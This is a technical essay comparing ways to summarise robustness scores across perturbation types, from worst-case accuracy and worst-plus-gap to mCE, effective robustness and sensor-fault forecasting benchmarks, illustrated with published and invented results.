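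Per-input worst-case accuracy is at most the minimum accuracy across perturbation types and at least 100% minus the sum of their error rates, or zero if that sum exceeds 100%. This range widens quickly as the number of types grows. A model with 95% accuracy on each of 15 types could have a per-input worst-case accuracy anywhere from 25% to 95%, with 46% if the errors were independent.

Readers therefore cannot tell from the score matrix which of the invented methods, A or B, is better by this measure. A's figure could lie anywhere from 0% to 35%, and B's anywhere from 0% to 60%. B has the higher minimum, but A would still score higher on this measure if its errors fell on the same images under every type while B's fell on different images under each. To find out, readers need the researchers to report the figure or publish the individual predictions.

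Per-input worst-case accuracy also requires the same inputs under every type of shift. An evaluator can blur and fog the same photograph, but the photographs and sketches in PACS show different objects, so only the average and the minimum apply there.

Adding a perturbation type to the test can lower the minimum and the per-input worst-case accuracy but never raise them, so a minimum over 15 types is not comparable with a minimum over five. The average can rise or fall when a type is added.

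### What each summary assumes

An average weighted by how often each perturbation occurs predicts accuracy in use, but it can still hide a complete failure on one type. A model with 95% accuracy on 14 types and 0% on fog averages 88.7%. If fog makes up a fifteenth of all inputs, 88.7% correctly predicts overall accuracy. But the average doesn't show how errors are distributed among users, and a user whose inputs are all foggy would get 0% accuracy.

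The minimum is useful when the frequencies are unknown. Föll, Dubatovka and colleagues (2022), in *Gated Domain Units for Multi-source Domain Generalization*, assume that training domains and new domains contain the same underlying sources in different proportions. One of their examples is tumour images from several hospitals, where the variation comes from the patients, tissue staining and imaging, and not necessarily from the hospital itself. If perturbation types are the sources, accuracy in use is a weighted average of the a(j) with unknown weights, so it cannot fall below the minimum. This guarantee doesn't cover types missing from the list.

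The per-input worst case assumes an attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each input. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2022) defends this choice with the example of someone who tampers with stop signs and can try several attacks until one works. The paper also assumes that the attacker has the model and its parameters, and so can check which attack succeeds. For an attacker who has to commit to one method in advance, the minimum is more realistic. For ordinary weather, the per-input figure is too harsh, since no driver sees the same sign in every listed condition and needs every answer to be correct.

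A single unrealistic perturbation type can decide either worst-case figure. An evaluator can address this by restricting the list to plausible conditions, but has to do so before seeing the scores. Even with a sensible list, the minimum discards most of the measurements, and noise in the scores tends to make it too low.

### Quantiles and the mean of the worst few

The frequencies are often uncertain but not completely unknown. An evaluator may not know how common fog will be but still be sure that it won't affect every image. Quantiles and the mean over the worst few types suit such cases.

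A quantile is the accuracy that a model reaches or exceeds on a chosen share of the types. For example, a model reaches or exceeds its tenth-percentile accuracy on about 90% of them. A quantile doesn't reflect how bad the results below it are. Method A's median accuracy would remain 82.5% even if its accuracy on JPEG images fell from 35% to zero. Low quantiles also mean little for short lists, because with 15 types the lowest score alone represents the bottom 7%.

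The mean accuracy on the worst k types takes the size of the failures into account. It equals the lowest possible expected accuracy when the frequencies of the types are unknown but no type makes up more than 1/k of the inputs. Expected accuracy is lowest when each of the k worst types makes up 1/k of the inputs, because moving any of that share to a better type would raise the accuracy. The metric is the minimum when k = 1 and the average when k = n, the number of types. Financial risk managers use the same idea, which they call expected shortfall.

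| Summary (invented data) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 82.5 | 67 |
| Average | 72.5 | 66 |
| Mean of the worst three types | 66.7 | 64.7 |
| Mean of the worst two types | 57.5 | 63 |
| Minimum | 35 | 60 |

A is better if no type can exceed a third of the inputs, and B is better if one type can reach half. The ranking changes at a maximum share of 17/45, or about 38%. This is slightly below the 40% share of JPEG images at which B overtook A in the earlier calculation, because the other three types were equally common there, while here the harder ones can take a larger share.

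Summaries can differ just as much in real results. Aarnes and Setty's leave-one-out accuracies have an average of 71.6%, a median of 80.7%, a minimum of 13.4%, and an average of 37.7% over the two lowest.

Researchers can abuse the choice of k in the same way as the choice of split. Publishing the result for every k from 1 to n avoids this problem and requires no further experiments. If one method has the higher result at every k, it also has the higher guaranteed accuracy under any cap that is the same for all the frequencies.

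### The worst-plus-gap measure

An evaluator may also want to be more cautious than the minimum, because the worst type in the test is probably not the worst that exists. Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, propose a measure for leave-one-out tests on N domains that adds a margin to the worst result:

worst-plus-gap = worst error + (worst error − best error)/(N − 2)

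Lower is better, and the formula needs at least three domains.

They derive the margin by letting the errors on all possible domains range from a to b and assuming that the highest observed error is within (b − a)/N of b and the lowest is within (b − a)/N of a. The gap between the two observed errors is then at least (b − a)(N − 2)/N. The unknown worst error b exceeds the highest observed error by at most (b − a)/N, which is no more than the observed gap divided by N − 2.

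They prove a related result for errors spread uniformly between a and b. The worst of N random domains falls short of b by (b − a)/(N + 1) on average. The expected gap between the highest and lowest errors is (b − a)(N − 1)/(N + 1), so adding the gap divided by N − 1 to the highest error would give b on average. Their margin is slightly larger. Neither argument applies well if the benchmark's designers picked domains that all resemble one another.

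On Coloured MNIST, the worst-plus-gap score can pick a better model than minimum accuracy does. The label depends on the digit, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that uses only the digit has 75% accuracy in every domain. Suppose colour predicts the label 90%, 85% and 80% of the time in three domains. A model that uses only colour then has a minimum accuracy of 80% and ranks above the digit model, even though its accuracy would be zero in a domain where the colours were completely reversed. The worst-plus-gap score, where lower is better, is 20 + 10 = 30 for the colour model and 25 + 0 = 25 for the digit model, so it ranks the digit model first.

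Hwang and colleagues tested the measure on datasets with enough domains to know the true worst case. They made 101 versions of coloured MNIST, in which the link between colour and label varies from one extreme to the other, and similar sets from photographs of cats and dogs and from CIFAR-10. They gave DomainBed's 14 algorithms only a few of the domains, between four and 24 for MNIST, and then measured each algorithm's highest error over all 101. The table gives the rank correlation between each summary of the leave-one-out errors and that highest error, where a perfect predictor would score 1.

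| Dataset | Average error | Worst error | Gap | Worst-plus-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST (mean of 12 settings) | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Coloured cats and dogs | −0.55 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 with a coloured line | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

On cats and dogs, algorithms with a better average tended to do worse in their hardest domain. On coloured MNIST, selecting by the average found the truly best algorithm in nine of 36 runs, and selecting by worst-plus-gap found it in 25. The worst error alone did slightly better than worst-plus-gap there, so most of the improvement comes from using the worst domain rather than from adding the gap.

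Worst-plus-gap had a smaller advantage over the average on data without a built-in colour shortcut. Hwang and colleagues applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to the four domains of PACS and the four of a similar dataset, VLCS, which gave 64 domains per dataset. Worst-plus-gap had the higher rank correlation in all 12 runs, but the mean correlations were 0.71 for worst-plus-gap and 0.64 for the average, and in one run the difference was 0.004.

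These experiments measure success by the highest error over all domains. They show that the average is a poor predictor of performance on the hardest domain, but they are not evidence against using it to predict average accuracy.

Another flaw of the measure is that a model can improve its score by getting worse, which cannot happen with the average, the minimum, the quantiles or the mean of the worst few. Method A has a worst error of 65% and a best error of 10%, so its worst-plus-gap score is 92.5. If its accuracy on noise fell from 90% to 85%, the gap would shrink and the score would improve to 90. Penalising a wide gap is defensible when the gap arises because the model relies on a shortcut, as the colour reader did, but the formula applies the same penalty when one type is just harder than the others.

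### Attacks seen and unseen in training

Ibrahim and colleagues treat each kind of adversarial attack as a domain and borrow a method from domain generalisation called risk extrapolation. A network normally learns by reducing its average loss over the training attacks. They add a penalty for differences between attacks:

training loss = average loss + β × variance of the losses across attacks

The penalty pushes the network towards similar results on all the attacks it trains on. They judge the outcome mainly by per-input worst-case accuracy.

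On MNIST, one network was trained on unmodified digits and three attacks with the plain average loss, and another was trained on the same conditions with the penalty added. Per-input worst-case accuracy over those training conditions was 63.2% for the plain network and 63.4% for the penalised one. When further attacks were included, some of them stronger settings of the training attacks, accuracy fell to 3.4% and 25.9% respectively. Testing only the training attacks would have shown almost no difference between the methods.

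Much of the plain network's collapse comes from one attack, a version of DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the network's answer. The size of the change was limited to 0.11 in training and 0.4 in testing. Under this attack, the plain network has 7.1% accuracy and the penalised network has 64.8%.

| MNIST network | No attack | Average over nine conditions | Minimum | Per-input worst case |
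|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average loss | 99.0 | 60.5 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| With variance penalty | 90.0 | 66.1 | 42.1 | 25.9 |

The averages and minimums here are calculated from the accuracies that Ibrahim and colleagues publish for each condition. The penalised network does better on all three summaries, but they don't show that it is nine points less accurate on unmodified digits and almost 18 points less accurate on an attack that limits the total change to the pixels. Ibrahim and colleagues report results on weak attacks because without them the penalty would look like an improvement in every setting.

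On CIFAR-10 the choice of summary matters more. The next table covers networks tuned separately for each defence. "Single attack" means training only on an attack that limits the largest change to any pixel. MSD (multi steepest descent) builds one training attack by choosing the most damaging of three kinds of step each time. The first three numeric columns cover ten conditions, including no attack, and the fourth covers only four attacks that no network trained on.

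| CIFAR-10 network | Average | Minimum | Per-input worst case | Per-input worst case, new attacks | Average on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attack | 54.0 | 17.4 | 16.9 | 28.9 | 52.3 |
| Plain average loss | 48.4 | 14.5 | 14.2 | 16.9 | 26.5 |
| Average loss with variance penalty | 54.0 | 28.2 | 23.5 | 27.9 | 48.2 |
| MSD | 53.2 | 17.9 | 16.5 | 27.4 | 42.1 |
| MSD with variance penalty | 53.6 | 20.9 | 19.6 | 30.3 | 51.2 |

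The single-attack network and the average-loss network with the penalty both have an average accuracy of 54.0%. The penalised network has the higher per-input worst-case accuracy, 23.5% to 16.9%, which is the improvement Ibrahim and colleagues report in their abstract. The minimum and the per-input worst case can also rank networks differently. MSD has a higher minimum than the single-attack network (17.9% to 17.4%) but a lower per-input worst case (16.5% to 16.9%), although differences this small could be due to chance.

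Much of the penalised network's lead comes from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that alters the network's answer but sets no fixed limit on the change's size. The penalised network has 29.6% accuracy on this attack, compared with 17.4% for the single-attack network, but only the penalised network trained on it. On the four attacks that were new to every network, the single-attack network is one point ahead. The penalised network does much better on other unfamiliar attacks, with 63.5% accuracy against one that shifts colours and 31.8% against one that moves pixels, compared with 50.5% and 12.1% for the single-attack network. The evidence on unseen attacks is therefore mixed and depends on how different the new attacks are from the old ones.

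On the ordinary corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, the single-attack network has the higher average accuracy, 52.3% to 48.2%. The ranking reversed because the perturbations changed, not because the metric switched from a worst case to an average. The single-attack network also has the higher minimum, 43.7% to 40.6%, and it is more accurate on each of the 19 corruptions, so any quantile or weighted average would also favour it. The absolute figures are hard to compare with other work, because the undefended network has only 21.8% accuracy on these corruptions, whereas the baseline that Mintun and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10-C had about 73%.

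### Leaving out the attack that beats everyone

The penalised network's per-input worst-case accuracy of 25.9% on MNIST excludes one attack that Ibrahim and colleagues ran and reported separately. This attack repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the network's error, with a size limit of 0.4 instead of the usual 0.3, and the network's accuracy on it is 4.0%. Per-input worst-case accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy on any single attack, so including this one would reduce the 25.9% to at most 4.0%. On CIFAR-10, they left out a stronger version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, on which the penalised network has 5.3% accuracy. Including it would reduce the worst-case accuracy from 23.5% to at most 5.3%.

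Ibrahim and colleagues call these attacks "overtuned", meaning that nearly every model failed with the settings they chose. This is a judgement about the results and does not follow from the size limit alone, because the DeepFool attack they kept in the MNIST test also has a limit of 0.4.

There is good reason to leave out an attack on which every model scores close to zero, because it does little to show which model is better and hides their differences on the other attacks. If the MNIST test included the excluded attack, the penalised network would score at most 4.0% and a network trained on the single attack at most 2.7%, and readers could not tell from the published figures which scored higher.

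The argument is weaker when the figure is used to show how safe a model is. Someone who reads that a network withstands an ensemble of attacks 25.9% of the time may not realise that a slightly stronger setting defeats it almost every time. Ibrahim and colleagues say that a truly robust model should defend against the excluded attacks, whose changes people do not necessarily notice. They publish the scores on these attacks, so readers can work out the lower limit. A rule fixed in advance, such as excluding any attack that leaves all models below 10%, would also keep the exclusion from depending on the result the researchers hoped for.

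### Worse than guessing across 180 attacks

MultiRobustBench, the source of the knowledge sets used earlier, extends this kind of test to many attack strengths. Dai and colleagues evaluated 16 defended CIFAR-10 models on unmodified images and 180 attacks (nine types at 20 strengths each). The attacks include changing pixels, shifting colours, moving pixels slightly and altering the JPEG representation.

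They score each model by its competitiveness ratio. For an attack P, the ratio is

100 × (model's accuracy on P) / (accuracy of a specialist on P)

where the specialist is a small network trained directly on that attack. The ratio is 100 if the model matches the specialist, and a larger model can exceed 100. One leaderboard ranks the models by their average ratio and the other by their lowest.

Dai and colleagues divide a model's accuracy by the specialist's because some attacks are harder than others. If even the best model can only guess on one attack, every model's per-input worst-case accuracy will be at or below chance, whatever its other results. The ratio instead compares a model's accuracy with what a specialist has achieved.

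The highest average ratio was 67.76, and the highest minimum ratio was 3.30. The three models with the highest minimum ratios rank fourth, fifth and sixth by average ratio and have the lowest accuracy on unmodified images. Dai and colleagues conclude that defences have made progress on average, but that every model does worse than random guessing on its worst attack.

CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a program that always answers "cat" is right 10% of the time, and no attack can change its answer. No specialist exceeds 100% accuracy, so this program's ratio is at least 10 on every attack, three times the highest minimum ratio on the leaderboard. The benchmark's rules exclude such a program because they require a model that responds to small changes in its input, but the example shows that a high minimum does not always indicate a useful model. Similarly, when Dai and colleagues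 trained a network against limited pixel changes, its lowest ratio dropped quickly in the first 50 passes through the data. They explain that the untrained network was essentially guessing, so it still got about 10% right on the worst attack.

Some of the low scores probably come from the strongest settings. For L2 attacks, which limit the Euclidean size of the change, the leaderboard models trained on them used a limit of about 0.5. The test goes up to 2.5, and 16 of its 20 strengths exceed the training limit. For attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, the training limit was about 0.03 and the test goes up to about 0.1.

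A higher limit allows every change a lower one does, so a model's accuracy on a given attack type cannot rise with strength. The lowest raw accuracy therefore depends only on the strongest attack of each type, nine of the 180 attacks. The competitiveness ratio reduces this effect because the specialists also do worse at high strengths, but it doesn't remove it, since a specialist for size 2.5 trained at that size and the leaderboard models did not. Dai and colleagues do not report the ranking without the strongest settings, so it is unclear whether the models would still do worse than guessing at the strengths they trained on.

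The type of attack matters as well as its strength. The best of the 16 models averaged a ratio of only 38.48 across all strengths of elastic distortion, so its weakness there is not limited to the extreme settings. Elastic distortions also determined the worst-case results in some of the additional experiments. When Dai and colleagues trained networks for longer on an attack that limits the visible difference between images, the average ratio rose but the lowest ratio fell. The lowest ratio rose for each of the eight attack types other than elastic distortions, so the worst-case conclusion about longer training depended on that one type.

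The choice between the average and the lowest ratio can also change whether extra training data appears to help. Adding a million synthetic images to L2 training improved the average ratio but reduced the lowest one. When training combined three kinds of pixel change, the synthetic images improved both. A developer who read only one leaderboard could therefore misjudge how extra data affects the other measure.

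The worst-case ranking also depends on whether one takes the lowest ratio or divides the model's lowest accuracy by the lowest accuracy of any specialist. Dai and colleagues found that the second method kept the same three models at the top but reversed their order.

### One domain behind the average

Several results from domain generalisation show that an average can also rise because of a single domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) compares its method, TCRI, with six others, including ERM, the standard training used as a baseline in DomainBed. TCRI tries to separate features that cause the label from features that merely accompany it in some domains, and predicts using only the causes.

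The experiments use coloured MNIST and two-class versions of PACS and VLCS in which the link between the class and the image source is reversed between two domains. The table gives accuracy on each held-out domain for some of the methods.

| Dataset | Method | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | ERM | 71.8 | 72.8 | 10.0 | 51.5 | 10.0 |
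| Coloured MNIST | ARM | 81.9 | 74.5 | 10.2 | 55.6 | 10.2 |
| Two-class PACS | ERM | 31.2 | 42.8 | 97.6 | 57.2 | 31.2 |
| Two-class PACS | GroupDRO | 37.7 | 42.1 | 95.7 | 58.5 | 37.7 |
| Two-class VLCS | GroupDRO | 37.6 | 50.9 | 84.2 | 57.6 | 37.6 |
| Two-class VLCS | TCRI | 49.6 | 50.4 | 55.7 | 51.9 | 49.6 |

ARM, a method that adapts to each new domain, beats ERM by about four points on average on coloured MNIST. More than four fifths of that gain comes from the first domain, and the two methods are almost equally accurate on the third, where the colours are mostly reversed. Without the first domain, ARM's average lead would be about one point. Salaudeen and Koyejo use this case to argue that an average can hide poor worst-case performance.

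On the PACS version, GroupDRO's whole average gain comes from one domain. GroupDRO, which gives more weight in training to the domain with the highest loss, is 6.5 points better than ERM on the first domain and slightly worse on the other two. The first domain is also the hardest for ERM, so the minimum rises by 6.5 points too. A gain in one domain may be what a user needs, but readers can judge that only from the separate accuracies.

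On the VLCS version, the better method depends on the summary used. GroupDRO has the higher average by 5.7 points, and TCRI has the higher minimum by 12.0. TCRI's higher minimum is weak evidence that it is the safer choice, because the task has only two classes. A coin flip would be right about 50% of the time in every domain, slightly more often than TCRI in its worst one. Salaudeen and Koyejo take small differences between domains as a sign that a model relies on information that holds everywhere, but coin flips would produce equally small differences without using any information.

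On the PACS version, the TCRI variant that Salaudeen and Koyejo found best has a minimum accuracy of 62.3%, and another variant scores lower. The best variant's minimum is better than chance, but always predicting the more common class might come close, depending on how unequal the classes are. It would be useful for any table that ranks models by minimum accuracy to include this baseline's accuracy in each domain.

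Model selection can also change the minimum accuracy. Salaudeen and Koyejo selected TCRI models by how well they separated the two kinds of features, while the other methods used accuracy on validation data from the training domains. When they used oracle selection instead, the minimum accuracy of invariant risk minimisation on coloured MNIST rose from 10.0% to 51.0%. They say that TCRI still had the best worst-case accuracy, but much of the 40-point gap between the two methods had come from the selection rule. They also acknowledge that TCRI gives up features that would have helped if the new domains had resembled the old ones.

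## Rescaling scores and combining ranks

Evaluators can compute averages and minimums directly from the accuracies in the score matrix, but many rescale the accuracies first. They may divide a model's error by another model's error, or compare it with the model's own clean accuracy. Others keep only the models' ranks on each perturbation type. Any of these steps can change which model comes first.

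### Dividing by AlexNet's errors

Hendrycks and Dietterich rescale ImageNet-C errors because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often obscures an object more than a change in brightness does. Let E_c(f) be the error rate of network f on corruption type c, averaged over the five severities. The corruption error (CE) and mean corruption error (mCE) are

CE_c(f) = 100 × E_c(f) / E_c(AlexNet)

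mCE(f) = (1/15) × Σ_c CE_c(f)

A lower corruption error (CE) is better, and AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption type by definition. A network with a 45% error on a type where AlexNet has 90% gets a CE of 50. The competitiveness ratio in MultiRobustBench works similarly, but its baseline is a specialist model for each attack instead of AlexNet.

*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) also explains the division as an adjustment for difficulty. But the formula can be rearranged as a weighted sum of raw errors:

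mCE(f) = (100/15) × Σ_c [1/E_c(AlexNet)] × E_c(f)

The weight on each corruption type is 1/E_c(AlexNet), so the types on which AlexNet had the lowest error count most. If AlexNet had a 50% error on brightness and 90% on Gaussian noise (invented figures), one point of error on brightness would change the mCE 1.8 times as much as one point on noise. This weighting is reasonable if halving the error rate is equally valuable on every type. It is less suitable if every mistake is equally harmful, because it counts a mistake on an easy type more than one on a hard type.

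Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong, which would turn the mCE into the plain average error. Any baseline does give a usable score, but the ranking can depend on which one it is. The invented methods A and B have these errors:

| | Noise | Blur | Fog | JPEG | Average error | Mean ratio to reference 1 | Mean ratio to reference 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
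| A | 10 | 15 | 20 | 65 | 27.5 | 45.8 | 68.2 |
| B | 30 | 32 | 34 | 40 | 34.0 | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| Reference 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | | | |
| Reference 2 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 30 | | | |

For the same two methods and the same future users, A is better when the reference network performs equally well on all four types, and B is better when the reference performs well on JPEG images. With reference 2, JPEG compression has 47% of the total weight, above the share of about 40% at which B overtook A in the earlier calculation.

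The reference errors can also differ between papers. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different image pipelines for ImageNet-C, and it names the paper its AlexNet figures came from. It reports the plain average error beside the mCE, so readers can compare networks without relying on AlexNet.

### Comparing with clean error

A network can have a low mCE because corruptions do it little harm or because it is accurate on everything. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error, E_clean, first:

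Relative CE_c(f) = 100 × [E_c(f) − E_clean(f)] / [E_c(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet)]

The relative mCE, which is the average over the 15 corruption types, got slightly worse from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a much deeper network, even though clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mCE fell from 100 to 76.7. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that better accuracy explains most of the apparent gain in robustness.

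The two results are compatible. On a corruption type where ResNet-50 has a CE of 76.7, its error is 23.3% lower than AlexNet's in relative terms. Its clean error is 19.6 percentage points lower. If AlexNet's error on that corruption type is below about 84%, ResNet-50's advantage in percentage points is smaller on the corrupted images than on the clean ones, so its relative CE is above 100. ResNet-50 would still make fewer mistakes than AlexNet on the corrupted images.

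Models can rank differently on corrupted images than on clean ones, though. VGG-19 has a lower clean error than ResNet-18 (27.6% versus 30.2%) but a higher mCE (88.9 versus 84.7). About a third of the mCE gap comes from pixelation, where VGG-19 has a CE of 102 and ResNet-18 has a CE of 80.

The degradation ratio is a model's error under a perturbation divided by its clean error. It can rank models differently than subtracting the clean error does. Suppose one model's error rises from 2% to 6% and another's from 20% to 30% (invented figures). The first model loses fewer points, 4 against 10, and makes far fewer mistakes under the perturbation, but its ratio is 3.0 and the second model's is 1.5. The ratio penalizes very accurate models because even a small rise in error is large relative to their clean error. It also doesn't show when a model gets proportionally worse on both clean and perturbed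 data, since doubling both errors leaves the ratio unchanged.

### Averaging over severities

Both corruption-error formulas average over severities before dividing, so a point of error at severity 1 has the same weight as a point at severity 5. Dividing at each severity separately would give more weight to errors at low severities. If AlexNet's error were 45% at severity 1 and 90% at severity 5, a point at severity 1 would count twice as much as a point at severity 5.

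Averaging also makes quite different robustness curves look the same. Take two invented models:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of model X | 10 | 15 | 25 | 45 | 80 | 35 |
| Error of model Y | 30 | 32 | 35 | 38 | 40 | 35 |

X and Y have the same CE whatever the reference network, even though X is much better in light fog and Y is much better in thick fog. A minimum over perturbation types would not reveal the difference either, because evaluators usually average over severities before they look for the worst type. A model can therefore fail completely at severity 5 and still have an acceptable "worst" score.

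### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues correct for clean accuracy in another way, by asking how a model compares with ordinary models of the same accuracy. They first fit a curve β that predicts accuracy on the shifted test set from accuracy on the standard one, using 78 ImageNet models trained without any special robustness technique. Effective robustness is the difference between a model's actual and predicted accuracy:

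ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(standard accuracy of f)

The curve becomes a straight line after a logit transformation, logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If the fitted line were logit(β) = logit(x) − 0.6, it would predict a shifted accuracy of 68.7% for a model with 80% standard accuracy and 83.2% for one with 90%. The two hypothetical models from the first section, with shifted accuracies of 75% and 76%, would have effective robustness of +6.3 and −7.2 points.

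A technique can lower both accuracies and still have positive effective robustness, so a positive value does not guarantee that the technique is useful. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the shifted accuracy with the technique minus the shifted accuracy without it. On one test of small changes between video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5. On average, their shifted accuracy was higher than expected for ordinary models with equally low unshifted accuracy, but lower than that of the same models without adversarial training.

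Among the 204 models in the study, most robustness techniques gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data. For example, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, but another trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below it.

This comparison assumes that the standard test set resembles every model's training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows that the conclusion can reverse when this assumption fails. The paper compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images, using ImageNet-V2, a newer replica of the ImageNet test set, as the shifted data. The YFCC models appeared more robust when the standard test set came from ImageNet, but the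 ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust when it came from YFCC.

The reason is that a model tends to score lower on a standard test set unlike its training data. The fitted line then predicts a low shifted accuracy, which the model easily exceeds. Shi and colleagues propose predicting shifted accuracy from two standard test sets at once, one for each kind of training data, so that the line becomes a plane:

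β(x, y) = expit(w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b)

Here x and y are the accuracies on the two standard test sets, expit is the inverse of logit, and w₁, w₂ and b come from a regression. Over four shifted test sets, the average effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 to 0.77 points. For models trained on LAION, a larger collection of captioned images from the web, it fell from 5.96 to zero.

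These models were also used to fit the plane, which pulls their values towards zero. Downloaded models that were not used in the fit are therefore a better check. For published LAION models, average effective robustness fell from 22.59 points to 1.30. This average combines uneven results, because the models kept an advantage of 7.49 points on artistic renditions of objects but were slightly below prediction on two of the other three test sets.

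So most, but perhaps not all, of the reported advantage came from the choice of standard test set. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the correction requires knowing what each model trained on, so it does not directly apply to models whose developers keep their training data private.

### Eight sensor faults and three scores

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* avoids combining clean accuracy and robustness in a single score. Its benchmark, SensorFault-Bench, tests models that predict future measurements from the last 96 hours of sensor data. It adds one fault at a time to the input and leaves the values to be predicted unchanged. The eight scored faults are:

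| Fault | Effect at full severity |
|---|---|
| Drift | Readings shift by up to 0.75 standard deviations |
| Attenuation | Fluctuations shrink to a quarter of their size |
| Noise | Random error with a standard deviation of 1 |
| Spike | One reading per channel jumps by 7.5 standard deviations |
| Time stretch | Half the window is resampled by a factor of 5 |
| Time compression | Half the window is resampled by a factor of 0.1 |
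| Stuck sensor | One value repeats throughout the window |
| Missing data | All channels lose half the window |

The first four change values, the next two change timing, and the last two remove information. Each fault except missing data affects at most half of the eligible channels. Seven other fault families, related to the scored ones but distinct from them, are available only for training.

The four datasets cover air quality in Beijing, power from a wind turbine, readings from an electricity transformer (ETTh1) and road occupancy around San Francisco (Traffic). Models predict one quantity six hours ahead on the first two datasets, and every channel (862 in Traffic) 96 hours ahead on the other two.

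For each fault, the evaluators draw the severity at random between zero and full strength and average the squared error over the draws. They reason that a test at full strength alone could not separate a model that fails early from one that fails late. They then report three quantities:

- clean error, the mean squared error on intact inputs;
- worst degradation ratio, the highest ratio of faulty to clean error over the eight faults;
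- worst error under faults, the highest mean squared error over the eight faults.

The third quantity is the product of the first two. A model's clean error is the same for all eight faults, so the fault with the highest ratio also has the highest error.

On Traffic, a different model does best on each quantity. The table also gives the mean ratio and mean error over the eight faults. DLinear's clean error and the fourth column are calculated from other published figures.

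| Model (Traffic) | Clean error | Worst ratio | Worst error | Mean ratio | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | **0.453** | 1.676 | 0.76 | 1.296 | **0.587** |
| ModernTCN | 0.575 | 1.265 | **0.73** | 1.111 | 0.639 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.602 | 1.911 | 1.15 | 1.293 | 0.778 |
| TSMixer | 0.631 | 1.290 | 0.81 | 1.113 | 0.702 |
| DLinear | 0.68 | **1.177** | 0.81 | 1.081 | 0.740 |
| GRU | 0.726 | 1.284 | 0.93 | **1.071** | 0.778 |
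| Seasonal naive | 1.270 | 1.210 | 1.54 | 1.087 | 1.381 |

PatchTST, a transformer, has the lowest clean error. DLinear, a linear model, has the lowest worst ratio, and ModernTCN, a convolutional network, has the lowest worst error, at 0.728. The seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the previous day, has by far the highest errors but the second-lowest worst ratio, because it has little accuracy to lose.

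DLinear's win would be a poor reason to deploy it here, because ModernTCN has lower clean, mean and worst errors. The choice between ModernTCN and PatchTST depends on how common faults are. If each model's input contained that model's worst fault for a fixed share of the time and was clean otherwise, PatchTST would have the lower overall error until that share reached about 80%. PatchTST is therefore the better choice for a buyer with fairly reliable sensors, unless a short period of high error is especially harmful.

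The most damaging faults also differ between datasets. Value faults, especially noise, do the most harm on the air-quality and wind data, while availability faults (stuck or missing readings) do the most on ETTh1 and Traffic. The difference depends partly on what the models have to predict. When they predicted only the oil temperature on ETTh1, 96 hours ahead, instead of all seven channels, the worst fault changed from an availability fault to a value fault for all seven models.

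The benchmark also compares seven methods for improving robustness, each against the same model without the method. Adversarial training and training with random noise reduced the worst ratio most on the air-quality and wind data. On Traffic, the largest reduction came from fault augmentation, the only method that trains on the seven extra fault families. The reduction averaged 0.025 over five models, but all of it came from PatchTST, whose ratio fell by 0.174. The ratios of the other four rose by about 0.012 on average. This is weak evidence that training on related faults helps forecasting models in general.

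The faults are synthetic and occur one at a time, and the same severity may not mean the same physical damage for different sensors. A low ratio supports a claim only about these eight faults.

### Replacing the worst fault with the mean

An appendix to the benchmark paper repeats the analysis with the mean degradation ratio instead of the worst. TSMixer is still the best model on air quality, and GRU, a recurrent network, is still the best on wind power and ETTh1. On Traffic, GRU replaces DLinear as the best model. Among the seven methods, the best one changes only on ETTh1, from averaging several models to a modified training loss.

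The paper concludes that using the mean largely preserves its interpretation of the results. This is fair for the top-ranked models, but the lower ranks change more. On wind power, PatchTST falls from fourth to sixth. On Traffic, adversarial training raises the worst ratio by 0.023 but lowers the mean ratio by 0.002, so whether it improves robustness depends on which ratio is used. Both changes are close to zero, however.

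Switching from ratios to raw errors makes a bigger difference than switching from the worst to the mean. GRU has the lowest mean error under faults on air quality, DLinear on ETTh1 and PatchTST on Traffic, but none of them has the lowest mean ratio on its dataset. RevIN, a method that normalises each input window, raises the mean ratio on ETTh1 by 0.045 but lowers the mean error under faults by 0.026. The ratio rises because RevIN reduces clean error even more.

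The appendix also calculates an mCE, using the seasonal naive forecast instead of AlexNet as the reference. This ranks the models in almost the same order as mean error does, with the same leader on all four datasets. Even the worst fault raised the naive forecast's error by only 21% to 35%, depending on the dataset, so dividing by its errors gave the faults fairly similar weights. The reference would matter more if its errors differed greatly between faults. The reference can also affect which fault looks worst for a given model, so the researchers prefer to divide by the model's own clean error.

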